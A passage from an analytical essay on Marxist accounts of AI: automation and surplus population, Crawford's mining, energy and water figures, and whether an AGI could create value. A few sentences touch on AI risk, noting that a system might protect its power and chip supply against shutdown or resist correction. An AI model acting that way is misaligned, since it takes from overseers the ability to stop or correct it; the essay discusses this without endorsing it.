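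Dyer-Witheford had helped spread this view, and told DigiLabour that some self-criticism was in order. He changed his mind as Google, Amazon and Facebook grew into giants and turned online communication into data for machine learning. Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff go back to Marx's own version, in which capital builds social knowledge into machines it owns.

The other optimists are the left accelerationists, such as Nick Srnicek, Alex Williams and Aaron Bastani, who want to take over capitalist technology and put it to better use. Their programme often combines automation with a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Dyer-Witheford objects that people who lived on such a payment under capitalism would be at the mercy of whoever owned the machines. Unlike workers, they could not threaten to strike.

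A second objection concerns the technology itself. According to *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence*, a long summary of the book, Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff draw on a debate about logistics between Jasper Bernes and Alberto Toscano. Bernes argues that people can't simply sort technologies into good ones, such as antibiotics, and bad ones, such as nuclear weapons, because each belongs to a larger system. Modern logistics developed along with the search for cheaper labour, and workers who seized it would inherit a network that served that purpose. Toscano finds it romantic to think small communes could run anything so complex. He wants socialists to work out how to convert such systems, not just sabotage them.

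Accelerationists hope that AI will free people from capital, but Dyer-Witheford fears that "capital becomes free from the human". This could mean that firms need fewer workers, that they need as many but can replace them easily, or that they need none. He told Justie that the problem was perhaps less joblessness than powerlessness. But workers do not always lose power when firms need fewer of them. *Inhuman Power* cites pay of $300,000 to $500,000 a year for typical AI specialists, who could ask for that much because they were scarce. Some employees of technology companies have also used their position to protest against military contracts.

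### Automating the people who build AI

Steinhoff tested the autonomist view on these specialists, who ought to fit it better than anyone. For his doctoral thesis, *Critiquing the New Autonomy of Immaterial Labour* (2019), he interviewed workers and managers in the AI industry. His later book *Automation and Autonomy* (2021) covers companies around the world, from tiny startups to giants. He found that capital still controlled the work and was becoming less dependent on the people who did it. He concludes that the autonomists mistake "obsolescence for autonomy".

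In DigiLabour's *Marxism and Work in the AI Industry*, an interview from October 2021, he describes how the work was changing. Companies were handing the routine parts of data science to cheaper analysts, which is the Babbage principle again. They were also using machine learning to automate other parts, a practice engineers call AutoML. Choosing the structure of a neural network for an unfamiliar task took intuition, experience and trial and error, and one engineer called it a "dark art". AutoML generates many candidate structures, quickly tests them on the data and picks the highest scorers.

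Steinhoff calls this synthetic automation. Under Frederick Taylor's scientific management, a manager watched people work, wrote down each step and found the quickest way to do it. An engineer could then build a machine to follow the steps. AutoML took over some of the dark art even though nobody had written down its steps. So a value theorist can explain how a machine is designed, and the example counts against the labour theory of automation in its original form.

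AutoML is still a favourable case for automation, because people decide which structures the program may try and what counts as a good result, and a computer can score thousands of networks quickly. It can't score as quickly whether a nurse has reassured a patient. Steinhoff himself calls the possibility "nascent", and interviews can show how a job is changing but not how many jobs will disappear. He also expects companies to depend less on human data, partly by generating synthetic data.

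### Surplus population and AGI

Marx argued in *Capital* that mechanisation creates a surplus population of people whom employers need only at times or not at all. Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff think AI may enlarge this population, though not through sudden mass unemployment. Dyer-Witheford speaks of a "slow tsunami" in which jobs disappear in one industry after another, in step with recessions and financial crises. In the meantime, a driver might ride in a convoy of self-driving lorries, or a few call-centre workers might answer the questions that software can't. They cite a 2017 International Transport Forum report, which forecast that driverless technology could replace 4.4 million of the 6.4 million lorry drivers in Europe and the United States.

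Dyer-Witheford compares the whole process to primitive accumulation in reverse. Marx used "primitive accumulation" for the expulsion of peasants from the land, which gave factories their workforce. In reverse, capital pushes workers aside and eventually discards them.

He allows centuries for this, so the forecast is hard to test. High employment doesn't count against it, because he also expects people who lose their jobs to take whatever work they can find, however insecure. Not all Marxists share the forecast. George Caffentzis argues that when one sector replaces workers with machines, another comes to rely more on labour, and he points to the growth of service jobs since the 1980s. If the issue is powerlessness, the share of income going to wages and the success of strikes would be better evidence than the unemployment rate.

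The forecast also creates a problem for Marx's theory. If only human labour yields surplus value, an economy without workers would have no profits, and capital could never become free of people. Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff respond by arguing that a sufficiently general AI could be a worker.

They therefore need AGI to be at least conceivable, whereas Pasquinelli rejects the idea of autonomous AI. Dyer-Witheford said in 2019 that AGI was still science fiction, but he did not conclude that it was impossible, and the book has a chapter on it. According to Khreiche, the three prefer the term AGI to "human-level machine intelligence" because they don't want to assume that a general intelligence must resemble ours. They imagine a capitalism in which people have become "outdated hardware".

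In *Inhuman Power*, the machines might do exactly what their owners want, and most people would still lose their place in the economy because profit no longer required them. The argument for AI risk describes a different danger, in which a system with the wrong goal escapes its owners' control. Both could happen. Dyer-Witheford told Justie that computer scientist Stuart Russell's warnings about existential threats from AI confirmed the book's perspective, even though Russell starts from a different position.

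### Revolution and determinism

Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff conclude that only a communist revolution can prevent humanity from becoming obsolete. As long as firms compete, each has to cut costs and speed up sales, and one that declined to automate would lose to one that did. They sketch an alternative that includes expropriating the AI companies, owning the technology collectively and working much shorter hours. Dyer-Witheford also lists seven conflicts already under way, from strikes by warehouse workers and food couriers to campaigns against facial recognition.

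The authors disagree about what should follow. Some are interested in a communist transhumanism, which would use technology to change human beings. Dyer-Witheford leans towards degrowth, a deliberate reduction in economic output that would also reduce reliance on AI. With Mularoni he has developed this into "biocommunist" planning, which would count the ecological footprint of digital networks as well as the labour that maintains them. They would require AI to pose no threat to human existence. If it ever showed signs of being a form of life, they might let some of it develop without serving any human purpose.

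The word "only" in the authors' conclusion is hard to justify. Dyer-Witheford's objection to a basic income is a good one, but it applies to just one reform. Public ownership of datacentres would give people some power over the machines without abolishing capitalism, and he counts alternative forms of ownership among the issues today's protesters raise. A revolution might also fail to stop the process. The authors say states support AI partly for military reasons, and a communist country with armed rivals would still have those reasons.

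Their reliance on competition invites the charge of determinism. In an essay for e-flux, Pasquinelli criticises readings of Marx that explain the industrial revolution by technological innovation alone. *Inhuman Power* avoids that kind of determinism because it treats the pursuit of profit as what drives technology. But this view can also be deterministic, and Steinhoff accepts the word. He told DigiLabour that capital resembles an algorithm with one narrow goal, increasing value, and that competition forces both workers and capitalists to serve it. He calls this the "shunned determinism" at the core of Marx's theory.

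The book is more cautious. Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff write that AI's future should cause "political vertigo", which suggests they don't think they know the outcome. This is compatible with Steinhoff's remark if competition pushes every firm towards automation but doesn't guarantee that automation will work or pay. Their own examples support this weaker claim. IBM had every reason to succeed with Watson in medicine but did not, and Dyer-Witheford notes that much service work is still too cheap to automate.

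Khreiche's main criticism is that the book deals only briefly with ecology. He says it could have pursued the connection with the smart city, whose sensors both use energy and measure its use. Steinhoff makes almost the opposite complaint about Crawford's *Atlas of AI*. He agrees with her that AI is linked to environmental destruction, exploitation and racial discrimination, but thinks she can't explain why because she lacks a theory of capital.

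## Crawford: AI as an industry of minerals, energy and data

Crawford starts with the objects and places that companies need to build and run AI systems, such as mines, warehouses and power stations. Much of her account is quantitative, so it is easier to check than a theory of value.

### One Echo, from mine to waste

*Anatomy of an AI System* (Crawford and Joler, 2018) is a study of the Amazon Echo, a loudspeaker that answers spoken requests. The work, held by the V&A museum in London, consists of a large diagram and an essay in 21 parts. From left to right, the diagram follows the Echo's materials from ore in the ground through smelters, component makers and assembly lines to the customer's home and then the waste dump. From top to bottom, it runs from the person speaking to the Echo down to the human knowledge that AI companies use to train their software.

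Crawford and Joler say that a large AI system draws on materials, labour and data, and that the customer supplies some of the labour and data. For example, a customer who buys an Amazon Echo also helps to train its software, Alexa, without pay. If she has to reword a question, Amazon can infer that Alexa got it wrong, and if she lets a song she requested play, Amazon can infer that Alexa got the request right.

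Crawford and Joler draw each stage of production as a triangle adapted from Marx. Workers use means of production to make a product, which becomes a material for the next stage, as when a smelter's metal goes to a component maker. They write that each stage creates a surplus from which somebody profits. To illustrate this, they compare a cobalt miner in the Congo, who earned about a dollar a day, with Jeff Bezos, then head of Amazon, who made an average of $275 million a day in early 2018. The miner would need more than 700,000 years to earn what Bezos made in one day.

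The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't measure surplus value, because Bezos's gain was mainly a rise in the price of his Amazon shares. Marx measures exploitation by the ratio of unpaid to paid labour time, not by the gap between two incomes, so by his measure a well-paid engineer could be more exploited than a badly paid miner.

The diagram shows that connections exist more convincingly than it shows how large they are. Crawford and Joler admit that a full accounting is almost impossible. Intel, for example, had more than 19,000 suppliers and took over four years to make sure that its processors contained no tantalum from the Congo. But Crawford and Joler also claim that a spoken command to an Echo takes vastly more resources than a person would need to flick a light switch, which compares a whole network with a single action. A fair comparison would divide the network's resource use among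 all the commands it handles, and also count the copper and the power station behind the switch.

### From lithium to the data centre

The supply chain that Crawford (2021) traces most closely in *Atlas of AI* begins at Silver Peak, a Nevada mining town of about 125 people. A chemical company, Albemarle, pumps lithium-rich salt water from under the valley and leaves it in open ponds to evaporate. When Crawford visited, this was the only working lithium mine in the United States. Manufacturers put the lithium into rechargeable batteries, and the car maker Tesla has a huge battery factory about 200 miles to the north. Such batteries power the phones and laptops people use to reach AI services, and data centres keep them as backup in case the grid fails. The batteries wear out and become waste, and even on the most optimistic estimate, the mine will last only forty more years.

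Each of these links is real, but Crawford doesn't follow any lithium from Silver Peak to a data centre. By the estimate she cites, Tesla alone used half of the world's lithium hydroxide, mostly in cars, so Silver Peak would still have plenty of customers without AI companies. Data centres need batteries only for short power cuts and can use lead-acid batteries instead of lithium ones. Even the Echo plugs into the wall, and only a separate base for it contains a battery.

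Some of the quantities are also unreliable. *Anatomy of an AI System* gives about 7 kilograms of lithium for a Tesla, while *Atlas of AI* gives 138 pounds (63 kilograms) for a Tesla Model S. The larger figure probably refers to lithium carbonate, which is less than a fifth lithium by weight.

Crawford makes a similar slip in her account of the first transatlantic telegraph cable, which needed 250 tons of gutta-percha, a latex from Southeast Asian trees. She writes that one ton took 900,000 trees, but also that a tree yielded eleven ounces. At that yield, a ton would have taken about 3,000 trees, and 900,000 is roughly the number for the whole cable. The telegraph companies still destroyed the forests, and by the early 1880s the tree had almost vanished.

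Crawford claims more generally that mining is profitable only because mine owners leave other people to bear much of the cost. Near Baotou in Inner Mongolia, waste from processing rare earths, a group of metals common in electronics, has formed an artificial lake containing more than 180 million tons of toxic powder. This is good evidence that the price of a device leaves out some of the damage, even though most of the metals go into products other than AI. Her historical evidence is weaker. She quotes Georgius Agricola, who wrote a famous sixteenth-century book on mining, as saying that mining does more harm than its metals are worth, but he was reporting the view of mining's opponents, which he went on to dispute.

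### Electricity and water

Electricity connects AI to the earth much more directly than lithium does. *Eating the Future* (Crawford, 2025) describes Colossus, a data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI built in South Memphis in 2024. It needed more power than the local grid could supply, so xAI installed gas generators that emit nitrogen dioxide and formaldehyde. The people who live nearby and have to breathe these fumes are mostly Black, and many already had asthma or other respiratory diseases before xAI installed the generators.

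Her figures for electricity need more correction. In *Atlas of AI* she reports that Emma Strubell and her colleagues found in 2019 that a single language model caused more than 660,000 pounds of carbon dioxide emissions, as much as five cars over their lifetimes. Strubell's figure was 626,155 pounds, for an AutoML search of the kind Steinhoff describes. Training one ordinary large model in the same study caused 192 pounds. But Crawford was right to worry about growth. In 2024 Meta reported that training its Llama 3.1 models caused 11,390 tonnes of emissions before counting its purchases of renewable energy, about forty times the figure for Strubell's search.

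Long-range forecasts of data centres' electricity use have done badly. Crawford cites a Swedish prediction that data centres would need about fifteen times as much electricity by 2030. They used about 200 terawatt-hours in 2010, and fifteen times that would be about 3,000 terawatt-hours. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated in April 2025 that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 and would use about 945 in 2030.

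*Eating the Future* says the IEA predicts that AI will use as much electricity by 2030 as Japan does today. The IEA's forecast of 945 terawatt-hours is slightly more than Japan's consumption, but it covers all data centres, including those that store photographs and process payments. Crawford also writes that Bloomberg predicts AI will need as much power as India, but the headline she cites attributes the forecast to the chip design company Arm.

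Crawford also gives no source for the claim that a query to generative AI takes at least ten times the power of a web search. In 2009 Google estimated that a search used about 0.3 watt-hours, and in August 2025 it estimated that the median text prompt to its Gemini model used 0.24. The Gemini figure is not conclusive, because Google measured its own product and left out training, but "at least ten times" can no longer be safely assumed for ordinary text queries. Generating video takes far more energy.

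The main example of water use in *Atlas of AI* is a data centre that the National Security Agency opened in 2013 in Bluffdale, in the dry state of Utah. Before it opened, its expected use was 1.7 million gallons a day. The agency at first refused to release the actual figure, and the city sold it water at well below the average rate. The case shows how a public body can hide its water use, but the agency built the centre to store intelligence data, not specifically to run AI.

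Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that American data centres directly consumed about 66 billion litres of water in 2023, mostly for cooling, and that the power stations supplying them consumed roughly 800 billion. Crawford writes mostly about cooling, so she may be focusing on the smaller part of the problem. But the effect on a place like Bluffdale can't be judged from national totals, because it depends on how much water the town has left.

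### "Neither artificial nor intelligent"

Crawford's best-known claim is that AI is "neither artificial nor intelligent" but a "registry of power". She uses "AI" to mean an industrial formation that includes politics, labour, culture and capital. In her view, it isn't artificial because people make it from natural resources and their own work, and it is a registry of power because it reflects and strengthens the position of those who can afford to build it. John Bellamy Foster, who edits the American socialist magazine Monthly Review, builds on this claim in *The Fetishism of AI*, an essay in the magazine's May 2026 issue.

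Crawford says that people who ask whether robots will replace workers overlook how employers already treat workers like robots. At an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey, she found time clocks everywhere and many workers wearing bandages or braces. Robots brought them the shelves, and the company measured how fast each person picked the goods. Workers could be off task for only fifteen minutes in a ten-hour shift.

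However, "AI" can mean either the industry or its software. The industry is not intelligent, but that doesn't show whether the software is. Researchers who call a system intelligent mean that the software can solve certain problems. Crawford objects that such systems can't discern anything without extensive training or predefined rules, but people need years of training too. In a note she cites the programmer George Neville-Neil, who argued that somebody who could beat a grandmaster but couldn't pass the salt would not be intelligent. This is a reasonable point about a program that only plays chess, but it has less force against a model that can also write software, translate a contract and explain a proof.

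### Enchanted determinism

Crawford and the historian Alexander Campolo introduced the term "enchanted determinism" in a 2020 paper about deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. These networks can predict well even though nobody can fully explain how. People describe them as magical and superhuman (the enchantment) but also trust them to find reliable patterns in human life (the determinism). One of the paper's cases is an attempt to infer people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Campolo and Crawford argue that combining enchantment with determinism gives developers power without responsibility, because the system appears to have discovered a fact about someone and nobody can be asked to justify it.

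Crawford extends the idea to the future of AI. In a passage Foster quotes, she calls utopian and dystopian views "metaphysical twins". One treats AI as the solution to every problem and the other as the greatest danger, but she thinks both treat it as a disembodied mind and so distract from the question of whom it serves.

This describes some popular writing well. But a shared assumption can be true, and "AI could become extremely capable" might be. Campolo and Crawford accept that little theory explains why deep learning works. A researcher who says that nobody understands these systems well enough to control them agrees with that part of their diagnosis, but she rejects the other part because she concludes that people shouldn't trust the systems. The argument for AI risk also doesn't require a mind without a body.

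### The metabolic rift

In 2025 Crawford turned to Marx's idea of a break between what production takes from nature and what it returns. Foster later named this the metabolic rift. On a small farm, people and animals eat what grows there and their waste returns nutrients to the soil. Industrial capitalism moved people to cities, so the nutrients in their food ended up as sewage in streets and rivers while the fields became poorer. In "Mapping Empires", a lecture at the Long Now Foundation that November, Crawford described how European countries then competed for guano, the nitrogen-rich droppings of seabirds, from islands off Peru. Marx had learned about exhausted soils from the German chemist Justus von Liebig, who called such farming robbery.

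Crawford argues that generative AI opens new rifts. Companies extract minerals that took billions of years to form and, as she said in the lecture, put them into chips that they generally use for one or two years. Data centres evaporate water that local people and wildlife need. Models also take in text and images and produce what she calls slop, cheap synthetic content that spreads online. Later models are then trained on this content, which risks model collapse. A reader who gets a summary from a chatbot no longer visits the website that paid somebody to write the original.

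The comparison with Marx's account of soil exhaustion works for fuel and ore, which companies take without putting anything equivalent back. A mineral's age matters little here, since common sand is also very old. Evaporated water returns as rain, but perhaps somewhere else, so the rift is local. Text is not used up in the way that a field loses nitrogen when wheat is harvested, because the article stays on the website after a company copies it. But the writer may lose income, and with it the reason to write another. The slop cycle also runs in the opposite direction from Marx's, in which soil suffers because waste does not return to it. Models may get worse because their own output returns to them as training data.

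Crawford also uses the economist William Stanley Jevons's 1865 argument that more efficient engines lead people to burn more coal. If the same holds for AI, efficiency will never solve its energy problem. Foster considers this effect inherent in capitalism. But a 2020 study by Eric Masanet and colleagues found that data centres handled about six and a half times as much computing in 2018 as in 2010 with only about 6% more electricity. Demand has since grown much faster. Whether efficiency keeps up depends on how much more people use AI when it gets cheaper, and we can't work that out from the logic of capital alone.

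### A resource for Marxists

Foster supplies the theory of capital that Steinhoff finds lacking in Crawford's work. He calls the present system monopoly-finance capital, in which a few giant companies use credit to expand far faster than their profits would allow. For him, people fetishise AI when they treat the technology as pure computation and the market as natural, which makes AI's present development look unstoppable. Crawford's account of mines and warehouses counters this by showing the social relations behind AI. Foster also finds the concept of the metabolic rift confirmed in her work, but this partly reflects his own influence, since she cites his book on Marx's ecology.

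Kirk, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, also cites Crawford when he argues that people fetishise AI by treating it as self-generating. Reid's *AI as Ideology* begins with her, then turns to Marx. A June 2026 article from World Ecology uses work by Foster and Brett Clark to dispute that computing power can replace natural resources.

Foster's political conclusion is harder to derive from Crawford. Foster wants people to replace capitalism with socialism, and finds hope in China's regulation of AI, although he admits that China's data centres depend on the same kinds of mines. Crawford reports that these data centres got 73% of their power from coal and emitted about 99 million tons of carbon dioxide in 2018. Social ownership could change who decides to build data centres and who profits from them, but they would still need electricity.

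### What a supply chain can't reveal

Crawford compares AI to what the historian Lewis Mumford called a megamachine, an enormous system made up of many people's work. Mumford's main modern example was the Manhattan Project, in which 130,000 people built the atomic bomb, most of them without knowing what it was for. The bomb depended on mines, power stations and a long supply chain, but this didn't make it any less destructive, and people needed physics and a test to know what it could do.

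Crawford accepts this kind of evidence elsewhere. When she criticises software that claims to read emotions from faces, she relies on psychologists such as Lisa Feldman Barrett, who reviewed the research and found that facial expressions are not a reliable guide to what people feel. This is a good argument against the software's abilities, and it doesn't depend on how the software is powered.

Crawford's explanation of the energy demand gives some reason to expect more capable systems. She quotes the AI researcher Rich Sutton, who holds that the methods that make the most of computing power work best in the end, and OpenAI's estimate that the computing used to train a single model had grown tenfold every year since 2012. Companies pay for the electricity because they expect better results. Their spending doesn't prove that they will keep getting them, but it makes AI's growing energy use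 an odd reason to doubt its abilities. Spectre's *Toward AI Realism*, an essay from the left, treats the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as a qualitative advance, so a materialist can accept that the technology works.

Supply chains also matter to AI risk because people could try to stop a system by cutting off its electricity or its supply of new chips. If instrumental convergence holds, the system would have a reason to protect both, but whether it could would depend on its abilities.

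## Could a general AI create value?

Crawford's claims about mines and power stations do not depend on Marx's theory of value. The theory matters much more to *Inhuman Power*, which suggests that a sufficiently general AI could be a worker and so generate profit in a capitalism without people. Orthodox Marxists reject this, and some economists deny that profit requires labour at all.

### Why machines only pass on value

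Suppose people spend 1,000 hours building a machine that makes 1,000 units before it wears out. In Marx's account, the machine adds one hour to the value of each unit. If a worker also spends two hours on each unit, then each unit is worth three hours of labour, leaving materials aside. A machine that took just as long to build but lasted for 2,000 units would add only half an hour to each. Improving the machine in this way therefore lowers the value of each unit.

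According to Marx, as quoted by a critic in the socialist magazine Cosmonaut, means of production pass on only the value they lose in use, and so never more than they started with. A participant in *Do machines produce surplus value?*, a 2017 discussion on the World Socialist Movement's website, asked why a machine that took 1,000 hours to build should pass on only 1,000 hours of value when it can run for much longer. The economist Steve Keen objects similarly, according to a reader's letter to Cosmonaut, *A Reconsideration of Surplus Value, Machines, and Profit* (2022). Keen considers it arbitrary for Marx to hold that labour power can yield more value than it costs but machines cannot.

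One reply is that value is human labour by definition, in which case, another participant in the 2017 discussion wrote, "machines can no more add value than seas or trees can". This is consistent, but Marxists also claim that firms as a whole can't make a profit unless people do unpaid work. That claim is not a definition, so they still have to give a reason for it.

### Caffentzis on perpetual motion

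The American philosopher George Caffentzis defends Marx's position in "Why Machines Cannot Create Value", an essay from the 1990s collected in *In Letters of Blood and Fire* (2013). He compares Marx's theory with the physics of Marx's time. In the 1840s physicists concluded that an engine converts energy but cannot create it, which rules out a perpetual motion machine. Caffentzis finds a similar law in Marx, that a machine cannot create value or pass on more value than it loses.

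The physicist Hermann von Helmholtz thought inventors wanted perpetual motion because work is money. Caffentzis replies that in Marx's theory even a working perpetual motion machine would create no value. It would cost nothing, so it would have no value to pass on to its products, and its owner could make money only by producing more cheaply. Caffentzis compares this to an alchemist who makes so much gold that gold becomes cheap.

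*Inhuman Power* opens with Geordie Rose, a Vancouver entrepreneur who wanted to build robots with human-level intelligence and said that success would be "the most valuable thing ever created". If the robots could copy themselves at no cost, they would, like sunlight, have no value in Marx's sense.

The comparison with physics makes the theory clearer but doesn't support it. Physicists could measure the energy that went into an engine and the energy that came out, and might have found a difference. Nobody can test value this way, because the hours a machine passes on are by definition hours people spent on it. The alchemist's gold would also get cheaper under any theory in which prices depend on supply.

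A firm that employs nobody and still makes a profit is a harder case. Marx raised it, and Caffentzis adopts his answer that the profit comes from workers elsewhere. Investors move their money to wherever it earns most, which tends to equalise the rate of profit across industries. Goods from highly automated industries therefore sell above their value, and goods from industries with many workers sell below theirs.

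Suppose two firms invest £100 each. One spends it all on machines and materials. The other spends £20 on these and £80 on wages, and its workers produce £40 of surplus value. If both firms use up everything they bought, their goods have values of £100 and £140. If both earn the same rate of profit, each sells its goods for £120. The firm without workers then makes a profit of £20, all of it from surplus value produced by the other firm's workers.

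Someone who saw only the prices would know that each firm earned 20%, but not where the profit came from. Caffentzis relies on Marx's statement that total profit equals total surplus value and total price equals total value. Economists have argued since the early twentieth century that the two equalities can't generally hold together once machines and materials also sell at these adjusted prices, and Marxists still dispute this. A more important limit is that the explanation depends on the second firm. Caffentzis accepts that highly automated industries require a larger mass of exploited workers elsewhere, so he can explain how one firm profits without workers, but not how a whole economy would.

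He also points out that automation had not reduced the amount of work. By his figures, total weekly wage labour in the United States grew by 57% between 1970 and 1993, even as companies brought in robots and computers. This is good evidence against predictions that work would end, but it doesn't show that machines create no value, because firms that profited from both machines and workers would also have kept hiring.

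Caffentzis thinks that Marx had political reasons for his theory. In the 1860s the supporters of industry told workers that machines could break their resistance, and some members of the International Workingmen's Association concluded that trade unions were useless in the long run. A theory in which all profit comes from workers gave them grounds to reject that conclusion. Marx could instead have argued that machines create value, but that this value belongs to everyone because science and social labour produced the machines. Caffentzis is probably right that the theory was useful to the workers' movement, but that doesn't show that it is true.

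### What is special about human labour?

If a person's hours count towards value and a machine's don't, there should be some relevant difference between them. In his best-known suggestion, quoted in Socialist Studies' *The Night Shift* (2024), Marx says a bee's honeycomb would put many architects to shame, but even the worst architect plans the building in his mind before he constructs it. He treated working animals as means of production, like machines, whereas Adam Smith had called a farmer's cattle productive labourers. Cockshott and Renaud (2016), in *Humans robots values*, compare the two views and ask whether modern biology still supports a sharp line between human and animal work. They emphasise that animals can do only certain kinds of work.

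In *Why Machines Don't Create Value* (2021), an article in Cosmonaut, Ian Wright defends Marx's claim that labour alone creates value. He argues that people have universal causal powers, while machines have particular ones. On this view, only people can raise the general level of profit. In a reply to critics, also in Cosmonaut, Wright considers robot taxi drivers that can notice new market opportunities. He says that only people could create new surplus value in this case, by upgrading the robots, replacing them or inventing a new form of transport.

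This argument may work for robot taxis, but an AGI would by definition match people across most cognitive tasks. If it could also redesign the taxi service, it would have the powers that Wright says only people have. He would then have to say either that nobody can build such a system or that it would create value. *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), another Cosmonaut article, points out that the argument is not Marx's either. Marx opened his *Critique of the Gotha Programme* by denying that labour has a supernatural creative power, since nature also produces useful things.

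Caffentzis suggests that labour creates value because workers can refuse to do it. An employer has to allow for strikes, slow work and resignations, but a loom can't refuse to work. He rules out skill as the difference because he accepts that a computer could in principle follow any procedure that a worker can. His explanation avoids Wright's difficulty, but it means that an AGI which refused tasks or bargained over them might create value too. AI-risk researchers worry about much the same behaviour, because a system that can refuse work may also resist correction.

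### The AGI as a wage worker

The third chapter of *Inhuman Power*, "Perfect Machines, Inhuman Labour", first asks whether an AGI could perform labour in Marx's sense. According to *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence*, Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff dispute Marx's assumption that only people can plan, imagine and create. Khreiche adds that they draw on animal studies and on AlphaGo, a program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo played moves that people would have called creative if a human had made them.

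The three regard a system that performs one strictly defined task as a machine, however inventive it is, so they don't conclude that AlphaGo labours. Human labour power can be applied to almost any task, so they look for the same generality in an AGI. It would have to learn, predict and plan well enough to do jobs that nobody had programmed it to do, in unfamiliar surroundings. They leave open whether it would also have to be conscious.

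The book argues that a capacity for labour would still not be enough for an AGI to create value. If a company bought an AGI and put it to work, the AGI would be fixed capital like any other machine. To create value, it would have to occupy the social position of a wage worker, whom Marx called "doubly free". Wage workers are legally free to sell their capacity to work, but they have to sell it because they are also "free" of any other way to live.

 

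*Robo-Revolution* likewise treats this double freedom as a condition for a market in labour.

An AGI would therefore have to be a legal person that sold its own labour power. It would also need things it could get only by buying them, such as electricity and computing power. It would compete for jobs with people and other AGIs, update its software much as workers retrain, and have interests opposed to its employer's.

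If all this were true, Marx's account of exploitation would apply to AGIs much as it does to people. Suppose an AGI runs for 24 hours a day and earns enough in two hours to pay for its electricity and computing power. The other 22 hours are surplus labour. But it isn't clear what an hour of an AGI's labour is. A program on twice as many chips may finish a job in half the time, or run as two copies that do a job each. Marx's theory has no rule for counting such a program as one worker or two.

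The chapter also discusses a "perfect machine" that copies itself from raw materials in its surroundings. Its value would fall towards zero, and the chapter suggests that a machine this advanced would stop being fixed capital and become living labour. Its cheapness isn't enough to show this, since sunlight is free too and Marxists don't think it creates value. The argument needs the social conditions as well.

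The legal condition is difficult to defend, however. It implies that if a parliament freed all AGIs overnight and they kept doing the same work for the same customers, they would begin to create value. Value-form theorists can accept this because they regard value as a social relation, but Marx's remarks on slavery suggest a different view. Enslaved people on cotton plantations in the American South could not sell their labour power, yet Marx writes in *Capital* that the export of cotton turned their overwork into a means of producing surplus value. If they created value, legal freedom cannot be necessary for creating it.

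Companies would also have little reason to free their AGIs, since they would then have to pay systems they could otherwise own. People with other motives might press for a change in the law. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that legal autonomy for AIs would have moral value, beyond the practical benefits for people that its author claimed in an earlier post. By the criteria in *Inhuman Power*, such a reform could help create an AI working class.

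### An economy without workers

Suppose that nobody works, no AGI earns a wage, and an economy begins the year with 100 identical machines. Before they wear out, they build 110 new ones from materials that cost nothing. The Russian economist Vladimir Dmitriev argued in the 1890s that an economy could yield a profit in this way without any labour. Ian Steedman took up the argument in a 1985 exchange with Tessa Morris-Suzuki about robots and capitalism in *New Left Review*. Morris-Suzuki had argued that as factories automate, firms depend more and more on the people who develop new products and software.

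In Marx's terms, each machine has a value of v hours of labour. Since nobody adds any labour, the 110 new machines can contain only the value passed on by the 100 old ones, so 110v = 100v, which is true only if v is zero. New value, surplus value and the value of the capital are therefore all zero. The rate of profit, measured in labour time, would be zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

Yet the owners have ten more machines than they started with. If a machine sells for £1,000, they have turned £100,000 into £110,000, a profit of 10%. At £5 a machine they would still have made 10%, because the same price applies to old and new machines.

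An orthodox Marxist can still define value as labour time if she gives up the claim that all profit comes from surplus value. Or she can say that the owners' gain is not profit, because profit in her sense requires wage labour. Her theory of capitalism then survives but no longer covers this economy, even though its firms may still own machines, sell goods and compete. She would need another theory to explain what they do.

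Steedman's position also has problems. The example assumes that 100 machines can produce 110 and that the owners keep the extra ten. Technology explains why there is a surplus, but the owners receive it only because of property rights. Anyone who accepts Steedman's position must also stop using unpaid labour time to measure exploitation in such an economy, because people who own no machines may be desperately poor, but nobody is making them work for free.

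The 10% rate might not last, either. At that rate the number of machines doubles about every seven years, so the owners would eventually run short of land, metals or electricity. Whoever controlled these could take much of the profit as rent. Dmitriev's argument shows that profit is possible without labour, but it doesn't show that the rate could stay the same indefinitely.

### Would this still be capitalism?

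Socialist Studies argues that a general AI could not create value. If self-replicating robots did all the necessary work, nobody would produce surplus value, so there would be no capitalism. The article cites Kjøsen's earlier paper, "Do Androids Dream of Surplus Value?", and reports his view that even sophisticated robots are dead labour. This view is compatible with *Inhuman Power* as long as the robots remain property, but the book disagrees with Socialist Studies about whether a future AGI could become something other than property.

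Mason suggests in *Artificial intelligence and the end of capitalism* that Marx may prove right after all if machines do all the work and no one earns any money. Supermarkets would certainly struggle if their customers had no wages, but this problem of demand is different from a lack of surplus value. In Dmitriev's economy, the owners can sell machines to one another for as long as they want to expand, and they can use some of the machines to make luxuries for themselves. A government could also give everyone else an income to spend.

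The answer therefore depends partly on what "capitalism" means. If it means production by wage labour, full automation ends it by definition, unless AGIs become the wage workers. If it means private owners competing and reinvesting for profit, it could continue after those owners no longer needed workers. Under the first definition, the end of capitalism sounds more reassuring than it would be for people who had lost their jobs and owned no machines.

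Before full automation, the two theories can lead to different expectations about profit. In Marx's theory, if only 1,000 workers are left and each works eight hours a day, they can't produce more than 8,000 hours of surplus value a day, even if their wages fall to nothing. This limits total profit, measured in labour time, however many machines they run. Steedman's approach has no such limit, because a physical surplus can grow while the workforce shrinks. The theories are hard to compare with real profits, because firms report profits in money and economists disagree about how to convert money into hours.

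Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff can worry about capital's independence from people without claiming that an AGI could create value. In Dmitriev's economy, capital does without people even though the machines remain ordinary property and never earn a wage. Only someone who also wants to keep Marx's theory that all profit comes from labour needs the wage-earning AGI.

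## Does AI still depend on human workers?

Payrolls and contracts show how many people companies pay to build AI and whether companies hire fewer people once they use it, though company accounts can't show whether an AGI would create value. Marxists disagree about what the payrolls and contracts should show.

### Three predictions

Pasquinelli expects AI to keep a "critical dependency" on living labour. He describes both the input and the output of AI as microtasks, which models first extract from people and then automate. Crawford is more cautious and allows that the dependence could end. In a 2021 sentence that Foster quotes, she says that large-scale AI will rely on "extensive behind-the-curtain work by humans" until there is another way to create it.

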